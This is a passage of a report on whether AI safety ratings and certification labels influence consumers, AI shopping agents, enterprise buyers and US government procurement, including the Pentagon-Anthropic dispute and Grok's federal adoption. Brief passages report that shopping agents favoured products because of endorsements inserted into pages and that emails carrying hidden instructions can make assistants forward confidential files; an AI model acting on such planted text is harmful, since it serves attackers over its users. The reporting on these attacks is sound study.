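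For a developer, the most important result is that participants felt less inclined to use the chatbot again, because a developer earns nothing from users who leave. But participants had no other chatbot to switch to, and the study did not track whether they stopped using this one. People who keep using a chatbot after a warning may be nearly as easy to influence as before. In that case, a rating would protect them only if it led the developer to fix the product.

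Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the banners failed because people still felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

### Certificates and seals

A certification label shows that a system has met a standard, so it resembles a good rating more than a bad one. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found that labels increased people's trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high, but *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust.

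De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found the largest effects in *Beyond Black Boxes*, which reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to screen applicants. Those who saw a certification label scored 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale of intention to use such systems. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised the score by 2.2 points, and a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

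The researchers had recruited both groups through social media and direct messages, and the average participant was about 28. For the third experiment, they used 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The average score was 4.04 with the more detailed label and 3.40 without it, a difference of 0.64 points. This estimate is the best guide to the general public, but it is surprisingly low, because this time the researchers told the comparison group that the system had no certificate, which should have widened the gap.

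Contrary to Scharowski's finding, the label worked about as well for low-stakes systems that recommended music as for those that screened job applicants. It also hurt uncertified competitors, which scored an average of 3.03 among people who had seen a certified system and 3.32 among people who had seen no certificate. If consumers behaved like this in the market, one developer's good rating would put pressure on unrated rivals. However, the participants read a statement that the uncertified system had not received a certificate. Diners in Los Angeles got no such notice when a restaurant hid its hygiene grade, and they did not punish the restaurant.

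In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine deciding how much of an inheritance to let an adviser invest. One group had a robo-advisor, a program that invests on a customer's behalf, with no information about its quality. A second group had a robo-advisor certified by an agency, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it would follow the customer's preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. These differences had almost no effect on trust or on the amount invested.

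That result contrasts with what investors say they want. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. Stated preferences (what buyers say matters to them) therefore differ here from revealed preferences (what their choices show). But the experiment used imaginary money, so it can't show how people would treat their own savings.

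The results conflict, possibly because a label helps only when people have doubts about a system but don't reject it entirely. A certificate would help an unfamiliar program that screens job applicants more than it would help a service people already trust.

The organization behind the label also matters. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals did increase trust among people who trusted the institution that issued them. In Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues' (2025) *Bridging the Communication Gap*, 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, discussed labels for models' performance and energy use and said that the issuer's credibility strongly affected their trust. Parents who have relied on Common Sense Media's film reviews may therefore respond more to its AI ratings than to an unfamiliar start-up's. They might respond less if they learned that AI companies help fund the testing.

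### Traffic lights on invented products

The experiment that comes closest to testing a graded safety rating is Pfeuffer's (2026) *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most products carried a red, yellow or green light showing how well they met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and the rest had no label. Greener labels increased trust, acceptance and intention to use the product.

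Pfeuffer then showed people pairs of labels and asked how much more they would pay for the better-rated product, as a percentage of the other product's price. The premium was largest for a green product over a red one. An earlier study of 102 people by the same researcher used the same colors to rate the data security and privacy of such devices. People again said they would pay more for a better rating.

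These answers probably overstate how much a rating would influence buyers in a shop. Participants didn't have to pay, and the products had computer-generated pictures and made-up brand names, so there was little besides the label to judge them by. A real buyer would also know the price, have heard of some brands and have friends who used one of the products.

People rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light. This is a problem for the theory that sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily, because the theory depends on buyers assuming the worst about a seller who doesn't. If buyers assume that an unrated product is average, a developer with a red-light product does better by avoiding a rating, and one with a yellow-light product gains nothing by seeking one.

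The lights did not change people's opinions of the brands. A parent who sees a bad rating for one company's teen chatbot might therefore still trust its other products. But participants saw each brand with its label only once, so repeated bad ratings could have more effect.

Consumers also weigh safety against other features. In Wang, Min and colleagues' (2025) *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, 957 women at a hospital in China's Hebei province could choose either of two hypothetical health chatbots or neither. They preferred accurate answers and privacy protection, which are related to safety, but they also wanted the chatbot to be free.

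In a 2026 survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for people. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear link with the amount. If the relationship is causal, a good rating would bring a developer more customers rather than let it charge each one more. The median monthly amount was $8.99 for help at work but $2 for mental health and emotional support. If those answers are a guide, developers can expect little extra subscription revenue from making mental health and emotional support safer, although Common Sense Media has found some of the most serious failures there.

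### A label that people paid for

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used real money, although its label covered privacy rather than safety in general. The 610 participants earned coins worth two cents each. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or share personal data with an AI system and get a personalized basket worth 35. Shared data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then charge the participant 30 coins more for another product.

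Participants could then bid for a label that ruled out a leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price between zero and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. This gave them no reason to bid less than the label was worth to them, because a lower bid would reduce their chance of getting it without reducing the price.

Nobody could gain more than 15 coins from the label, since that was the difference between the baskets. But people who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins for it on average, while those who had avoided it bid 13.6. In one version of the experiment, participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, which made their expected loss 9 coins. AI users in that version bid an average of 17.3 coins, almost twice that loss.

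People will pay for a label when it clearly protects them from a loss. But they may not have been paying for privacy, because a comparison group that faced a random surcharge instead of a leak bid about as much to avoid the surcharge. The permitted range may also have influenced people who were unsure what to offer, since the average bids were close to its middle. Unlike this label, an AI safety rating cannot promise to remove a danger completely, and the sums at stake in the experiment were well under a dollar.

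In the second round, people who had the label had nearly four times the odds of using the personalized service. Part of that difference may reflect who got the label, because people keener on the service had bid more for the label. Still, a good rating can increase the use of AI as well as move users from one product to another.

People in the experiment were also more likely to avoid the AI system when the danger was vague. When they knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half used the system, the same as when they faced the surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 34% used it if their age, gender and income were at risk, compared with 56% of those who faced the surcharge. AI safety ratings are usually vague in this way, because a label such as "High Risk" gives no probability. A more exact rating might reassure some users even if the product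 were no safer.

Erlei and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for better privacy. Those consumers were making purchases, so their choices are a better guide to the market than bids for a perfect label in a game.

### AI agents as shoppers

Some people now let AI agents shop for them, and ratings may influence agents' choices much more than people's. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents built on 17 models in more than 80,000 trials on a simulated shopping site. In each trial, the agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put one in the cart. The products' customer ratings differed by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive product cost at most 1.5 times as much as the other.

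A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models roughly 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Among 30 people who each made 50 choices from the same products, the difference was only 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

The researchers also added lines of text to some product pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" or an offer of free shipping. The table shows how much each feature changed a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, for five of the models and for people. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

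| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4* | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4* | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8* | 9.0* | 0.7* | -5.7* |
| People | 5.0* | 9.4* | 9.9 | – |

None of the ten lines tested was a safety rating. The closest was one that called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, and it had the largest effect. This suggests that an agent would also favor a product with an outside rater's approval if the approval appeared on the page. But the researchers had inserted the endorsement themselves, and the agents acted on it anyway. A dishonest seller could influence agents with an invented safety rating in the same way, unless the agents checked it on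 the rater's website.

Agents also followed their users' stated priorities closely. Endorsements lost almost all their effect when agents were told that the user did not trust experts. Agents told that the user valued experts highly nearly always chose the endorsed product and mostly ignored price and customer ratings. A parent who told an agent to put safety first would probably get a product with a high safety rating, while a parent who asked only for something cheap might not.

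Large gaps between ratings did not have much more effect than small ones, so an agent might treat the difference between a C and a C+ as decisive.

The tests used household goods and models that developers have since replaced, so the numbers may not apply to today's agents or to choices between chatbots. To find out, a researcher could adapt a test from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) that shows an agent eight listings, identical except that one has a customer rating 0.1 higher. The new test would use eight identical AI subscriptions and give one a better safety rating.

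### What sales and downloads can show

Ratings have modest effects on human buyers in real shops. Cherep and colleagues cite a field study of the furniture site Wayfair, in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. Those stars appeared beside the product, where shoppers were almost certain to see them.

Sales and usage figures for chatbots are harder to interpret. Character.AI had its best month for revenue 16 months after Common Sense Media rated it Unacceptable in April 2025. If paying customers left because of the rating, others replaced them. But revenue might have grown faster without the rating, and revenue is a poor measure of how teenagers who used the free service responded.

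Other news around the time of a rating can also raise or lower usage. Any change in Grok's downloads in January 2026 could have come from the scandal over sexual images rather than from its rating, since the scandal could have put some people off and made others curious. Before ChatGPT received its High rating, parents had reason to leave because of the Raine family's lawsuit and reason to stay because of the new parental controls.

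News can also change what people think of a developer without any change in its rating. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 fell between two editions of the AI Safety Index, so any users who switched from ChatGPT to Claude because of it were responding to news about the companies' values, not to a new grade. Such switching would show that some users can change chatbots quickly when they care enough, but not that a letter grade can make them care enough to switch.

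Even without other news, a small response would be hard to see. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and that number normally rises or falls by 200,000 each week. If a bad rating drove away 0.7% of users, the same as the share of people who changed health plans because of published ratings, the chatbot would lose 70,000 users, too few to distinguish from the ordinary variation by looking at a chart.

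Download counts include only new installations, so they also miss people who stop using an app without deleting it and people who use the chatbot through a website. A teenager who gives a false age appears in the company's figures as an adult. An app store could avoid most of these problems by showing safety ratings to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves installed and kept using.

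### Why many consumers may not respond

A rating can only affect consumers who know it exists, and the experiments don't test how many would find it on their own. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for the whole conversation, and Pfeuffer made people look at each product for four seconds before they could answer. Outside an experiment, people usually have to look for an AI rating. If one parent in 20 sees a rating and one in five of those acts on it, only 1% of families change anything, even though the rating strongly affects the people who read it.

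Users of free chatbots have little financial reason to reconsider their choice. They get no renewal bill that might prompt them to compare products, and a safer competitor cannot attract them by charging less. If the safer product costs money, they have to start paying to avoid a danger that may seem remote.

Many people also never choose an AI product. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told UK regulators that consumers will often encounter AI as a feature of products they already use. Someone who dislikes an AI feature's rating may have to give up the whole product, such as Google Search, to avoid it.

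Experience can outweigh a rating too. In Tausch and colleagues' study, learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust far more than the certificate did. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, the other 9,999 have no such experience to warn them. Their good experience is poor evidence about a rare danger, but it is more vivid and personal than a rating.

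Parents who act on a rating may also meet resistance from their child, who may like the behavior that led to a chatbot's bad rating. According to research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, users tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenge them.

Banning a chatbot could lead a child to use a less safe one. CCIA warned regulators that undermining mainstream AI services might push consumers toward less regulated ones with fewer safeguards. The association has an obvious interest in that argument, since mainstream companies would lose customers, but the risk is plausible for a teenager who loses access to ChatGPT and finds a companion app without parental controls. Ratings reduce this risk when they also cover the alternatives, because a parent can then see which would be safer replacements and which would be worse.

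## How companies and governments choose AI suppliers

A large company can pay someone to look for safety ratings that a family choosing a chatbot may never see. In surveys, enterprise buyers say security is almost as important as the quality of a model's output, but this does not show that they consult published ratings. The US government's AI purchases are better documented publicly, and they seem to have depended on contract terms, internal tests and politics.

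### What companies say they want

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a July survey of US managers with a say in their employers' decisions, including 500 at companies with 5,000 or more employees and 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999. The table shows the share of managers at the largest companies who called each factor "very important" in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. It also shows how often managers whose companies had changed their AI setup in the past year named the factor as a major reason. A dash means the published results give no figure.

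| Factor | Very important (5,000+ employees) | Major reason for a change (5,000+) | Major reason for a change (1,000–4,999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of output | 78% | 49% | 65% |
| Security, privacy and data handling | 75% | 48% | 65% |
| Legal, risk and compliance needs | 73% | – | – |
| Total cost | 52% | 22% | 28% |

The margin of error for each group of 500 is four percentage points, so the top three factors may matter equally. Cost clearly ranks lower. It mattered even less when people gave reasons for actual changes, as they cited quality and security each more than twice as often as cost.

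Buyers' reasons for actually changing supplier are better evidence than general statements of what matters to them, but they are still self-reports. A manager who chose a supplier for its lower price may prefer to cite security. The security category is also broad enough to cover a data leak, a new privacy law or a supplier that stores data in the wrong country, none of which need involve a safety rating.

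Many of the changes took no business from the existing supplier. Over the year, 44% of the largest companies added at least one platform, and only 5% cut the number they used. A company could buy a more secure product for its lawyers and keep paying for the old one for its other staff. Although 36% said they might replace a main platform within 12 months, 64% expected to spend more with their current providers.

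Other surveys from 2026 also found that large companies spread their work across several AI models. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies. They found that 81% of the companies were testing or running models from at least three families, compared with 68% in a survey less than a year before. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and they disclose this investment. They also disclose that the sample was not random and may favor companies that are ahead in adopting AI.

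In the same survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. This weakens the prediction that a good rating would help new AI companies most. A rating might reassure buyers about the product's safety, but it would not make the product easier to integrate or buy.

The a16z survey also shows how easily a developer's growth could be wrongly credited to its safety grade. Anthropic has led every edition of FLI's AI Safety Index, and from May 2025 it gained more ground among the surveyed companies than any other leading developer. But the executives attributed Anthropic's success in software development and data analysis to rapid improvements in its models' capabilities. Three-quarters of its customers were using its newest and most capable models.

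Trust in the leading developers grew while their grades stayed poor. About 80% of the companies in the a16z survey were comfortable with an AI developer hosting its models for them directly, up from about 40% in March 2024. FLI published three editions of its Index in that time and gave no developer more than a C+.

### What "safety" means to a company

For companies that buy AI, safety mostly means data protection, reliable answers and limited liability. For example, if a company uses AI to summarize contracts and the model invents a clause or the supplier leaks the documents, someone may sue, and the company will want to know who is liable.

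Yen (2026) found similar concerns in a survey of 123 senior managers, described in *Your enterprise customers don’t know how to buy AI*. The managers had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance, and they worried about leaked data. Yen runs a venture capital firm that invests in enterprise AI and wrote the article as advice to start-ups, so the sample probably leans toward companies that are keen on AI.

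In its company grades, FLI gives a lot of weight to catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm people other than the buyer. A purchasing manager who gives those parts of the grade little weight may still be doing the job well.

FLI also does not grade Microsoft, although Morning Consult's survey found that 73% of the largest companies had approved or were using Microsoft Copilot, compared with 47% for Google's Gemini, 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise and 20% for Claude. Copilot runs partly on OpenAI's models, so a buyer could look up OpenAI's grade of C, but that grade doesn't cover how Microsoft stores a customer's files or what its default settings allow.

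Benchmarks for AI agents are closer to companies' concerns. An assistant that reads email may receive a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files, and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures how often such attacks work. A company could use that result even if it isn't concerned about catastrophic risk.

### How a purchase works

Suppose a hospital group draws up a shortlist of AI assistants for 6,000 staff. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, based on a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers, found that an average of 14 people take part in a purchase that includes generative AI, twice as many as in other purchases. At the hospital, they might include a doctor, a lawyer, a security specialist and someone from finance. With more people involved, someone is more likely to bring up a safety rating, but each person has a particular job, and perhaps nobody's job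 includes considering catastrophic risk.

The buyers Forrester studied often used AI tools for research, then checked the results with people they trusted, such as colleagues elsewhere, product experts and industry analysts. Forrester sells industry analysis, so it benefits from that finding. Yen likewise found that personal referrals still help suppliers gain access to buyers. A published rating would have to compete with these sources or reach buyers through them.

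The hospital then sends each shortlisted supplier a questionnaire, typically about where it stores data, whether it trains models on customers' files, who can see those files and how soon it reports a breach. This step removes one of the main obstacles to voluntary disclosure. A consumer may not notice that a developer has left something out, but the hospital can easily spot a blank answer and demand an explanation or drop the supplier.

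Buyers might use a rating's findings to write questions for a supplier questionnaire, even if they ignore its letter grades. eWeek advised purchasing teams to ask suppliers for recent test results, any independent testing, and their plans for monitoring and for handling incidents. It also advised them to ask suppliers to explain any material changes to their safety commitments. For example, FLI found that four developers had weakened their promises to pause, and a buyer could ask them why. The article only gives advice, so it doesn't show how many companies ask these questions.

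Certificates save the hospital from checking everything itself. A SOC 2 report gives an independent auditor's opinion on a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over matters such as privacy and service availability. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To earn the certificate, a developer must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep checking and improving its processes.

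Developers earn these certificates mostly for good procedures, as they do FLI's company grades. A developer could hold both certificates and still sell a chatbot that misses signs of a suicidal crisis, because neither auditor grades the chatbot's answers the way Common Sense Media does. The buyer also has to check which products and offices the audit covered, because a certificate for a paid business service may not apply to the free version that employees use on their phones.

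Next, the hospital tests the product on its own work. More than 60% of Forrester's buyers had paid for some kind of trial, and only a little over a third planned to move to the full version with the same provider. Those figures cover business purchases in general, but they suggest that a buyer's own experience can easily end a sale. In a trial, the hospital might find that the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names, a problem no general rating would have revealed.

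Many companies cannot test AI tools thoroughly. A third of the managers in Yen's survey said their main obstacle was a lack of time and staff to research and test new tools. Ratings should be most useful to them, but 69% of the tools they mentioned came up only once. FLI's Index grades nine companies, so it could help with few of those choices.

If the trial goes well, the two sides negotiate a contract, which can set out what the supplier may do with the data, what happens after a breach, how much each side pays if something goes wrong, and how the buyer can end the contract. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, published an unusually detailed example in the autumn of 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a supplier must tell the government within seven days if a material change weakens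 a model's safeguards, makes its answers more biased or reduces its performance. The government may run its own automated tests for safety and other qualities, and suspend the model at any time.

The seven-day rule helps when a developer changes a product after a test, because an outside rater may not notice the change for months. The supplier still decides which changes are "material", but a customer that runs its own tests can check. When the government ends a contract for cause, the clause also limits what the supplier owes for removing its product to 25% of the order's value. An agency may therefore have to pay part of the cost of removing an unsafe product.

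Finally, the hospital has to find out whether its insurance covers mistakes by an AI assistant. Insurers pay the claims, so they have a strong reason to learn whether a safety rating predicts harm. Car insurers, for example, fund the crash tests at IIHS. An insurer that charged less for covering a highly rated product would give the hospital a financial reason to read the rating. But to set the discount, the insurer would need to know how losses differ between products, and AI raters have no data comparable to IIHS's figures on deaths in highly rated cars.

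### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same ceiling of $200 million each, although FLI's safety grades that month ranged from C+ for Anthropic to D for xAI. The Pentagon may have settled the amounts before the grades came out, and it may spend less than the ceiling on any of the contracts.

The dispute that followed was about Anthropic's limits on the use of its model, Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the company's account from a court filing. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. In September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

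On March 4, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The designation bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but that figure may be too high because the company is arguing its case in court.

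Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

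The two rulings are compatible because the laws set different tests. The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the contract allowed.

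Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could be applied to any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

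This dispute, which was not caused by a safety rating, shows that an important customer can want the opposite of what a rater wants. The appeals court took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A commander may consider a model unsafe if it refuses an order. FLI's reviewers, by contrast, treated developers' growing military business as an emerging risk after several companies relaxed their earlier limits. A developer that loosened its rules for the Pentagon could therefore win a contract but score lower in the Index.

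The case also gives mixed evidence on whether a powerful buyer can change a developer's terms. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Pentagon got the company to drop most of its restrictions. Anthropic kept the last two even though it expected serious consequences for doing so.

### Grok in the federal government

xAI's Grok had poor safety ratings and still gained access to the government. Some officials did avoid it because of safety concerns, but those concerns came mainly from the government's own reviews. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency examined several language models in a classified review in November 2024. It found security problems in Grok that models such as Claude did not have, and the result deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. FLI published its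 first Index a month later, so its grade cannot have influenced that review.

The Pentagon's AI office had also declined to use Grok under President Biden. Its concerns included weak safeguards, unclear sources of training data and too little testing by xAI, through simulated attacks, for flaws in its own system. Public raters look for some of the same problems, but the officials could test the product and question the company directly.

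GSA had a similar process for deciding which models federal staff could use. An official named Whitman told FedScoop that the agency approved families of models if they passed its own tests, and that it would take Grok's results to a safety board. Two people told Wired that an earlier deal for Grok had collapsed because of the chatbot's offensive output. GSA replied, according to FedScoop, that a particular model's absence was not a final decision.

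In September 2025 GSA announced a deal that offered Grok to federal agencies at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. GSA (2025) said agencies could upgrade to versions that met government security standards for cloud services. A GSA team that studied AI later concluded that Grok 4 was not safe or well aligned enough for general use by federal staff, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*.

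The internal tests had a visible but limited effect. GSA runs a site called USAi where federal employees can try different models. In early 2026, GSA staff added xAI's logo to the site as instructed, but it still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that safety concerns were the main reason xAI's models were missing. Meanwhile, GSA was selling access to xAI's Grok across the government.

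At the Pentagon, the team responsible for safe use of AI circulated memos about Grok's problems. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people who spoke to the Journal. The department still went ahead with Grok. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic refused, which gave the Pentagon a reason to prefer xAI that was unrelated to test results.

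Outside critics did not stop the purchases either. Axios (2025) reported that more than 30 groups wrote to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in August 2025 to complain that Grok was biased and lacked safety testing. They wrote twice more, and the third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), argued that OMB's own rules required agencies to stop using an AI system if they could not adequately reduce its risks. It relied on news reports of racist output and of sexual images of children.

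That letter did not cite any published safety ratings, although Common Sense Media had rated Grok Unacceptable six days earlier and FLI had given xAI a D in December. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026) did not cite any either. She relied on press reports, including what they revealed about the government's internal reviews, and asked whether the Pentagon had carried out its usual testing.

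Critics may have had good reason to leave out the ratings. The test under federal rules is whether a product's risks are acceptable, so a documented failure is more useful evidence than a low ranking. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch anticipated the objection that all language models have flaws and answered that other models' flaws do not excuse Grok's. A rating with a fixed minimum standard would fit that argument better than one that compares companies.

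Some agencies started using Grok before they had finished checking it. The Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory began a pilot in June 2025. In early 2026, the department still listed its pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as in progress, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*. The Department of Health and Human Services named xAI as a supplier for drafting documents and managing social media posts.

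On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a site for more than 3 million military and civilian staff that had previously offered Gemini. FLI had cut xAI's grade to an F the month before. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both products had passed Impact Level 5, a check on the secure handling of sensitive but unclassified data. The check covers where data is stored and who can access it, so Grok could pass even if it still had the tendency to comply with harmful requests that worried GSA's team.

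Approval did not guarantee use. *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Star, describes weak demand for Grok based on the government's inventory of its AI uses. Elon Musk and his Department of Government Efficiency had lobbied for Grok, and the latter had told Homeland Security officials to use it before their department had approved it. Price is unlikely to have deterred agencies, since Grok cost each of them 42 cents.

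Safety concerns may have contributed to the weak demand, but the inventory can't show how much. According to MyJoyOnline, it usually omits national security work, and agencies often left the name of the AI service blank. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the military had preferred Claude because it was more reliable. Brookings, a research institute, found that AI use of every kind was concentrated in a few large agencies, and that staff shortages, caution and slow purchasing held it back.

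### Do organizations respond more than consumers?

The table compares the three kinds of buyer. The column for public buyers includes school districts, and the one for consumers draws on the experiments with labels.

| | Enterprise buyers | Public buyers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A group that may include managers, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff | Officials, under pressure from politicians, courts and the public | One person, or a parent and child who may disagree |
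| Information used | Suppliers' answers, certificates, trials and referrals | Internal tests, security approvals and purchasing rules | Price, brand, friends' advice and their own experience |
| What safety mostly means | Data protection, reliable answers and limited liability | Data security; for the military, a model that will not refuse; for schools, protecting children | Avoiding harm to themselves or their children, and privacy |
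| Cost of switching | High for software built around one model, lower for firms that already use several | High where one supplier provides many services | Usually little money, but some effort and a change of habits |
| Evidence of response | Managers say security led to changes of platform | Some offices avoided Grok after internal tests; some districts blocked Google's AI | Labels change trust in experiments, with much less evidence about use |

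Enterprise buyers have stronger reasons than consumers to respond to safety information, and they can question suppliers directly. Among managers at the largest companies that had changed their setup, nearly half said security was a major reason. There is no comparable evidence for consumers. But this is evidence that companies respond to security concerns in general, not specifically to published ratings. Companies that learned about a problem from their own tests or a data leak might have made the same change without a rating.

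Companies that use several AI suppliers can respond to a safety rating more easily, but their response is harder to detect. Suppose a company divides its AI work equally among three developers, and one gets a bad rating. The company could move half of that developer's work to the other two within days, because it already has contracts with both. The developer would lose half its revenue from that customer, but a survey that only counted suppliers would miss the change. Alternatively, the company might keep the developer for routine tasks and feel no need to ask it to improve. To tell these responses apart, a researcher would need to know how much each company spent with each supplier before and after the rating.

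Government buyers have the most power to act on a rating, since one decision can cover millions of people, but they are the most exposed to politics. GSA's specialists and the Pentagon's leaders had access to similar warnings about Grok but acted differently. A rating probably has more influence where rules require officials to consider it than where a senior official can set it aside.

Public tenders could provide a direct test of whether safety ratings affect buyers' choices, because many governments publish how they score bids. For example, a city might award up to 60 points for quality, 30 for price and 10 for an outside safety rating. If supplier A scored 52, 25 and 4, for a total of 81, and supplier B scored 50, 24 and 8, for a total of 82, B would win. Without the safety points, A would have won by 77 to 74, so anyone could recalculate the totals and see that the rating decided the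 contract.
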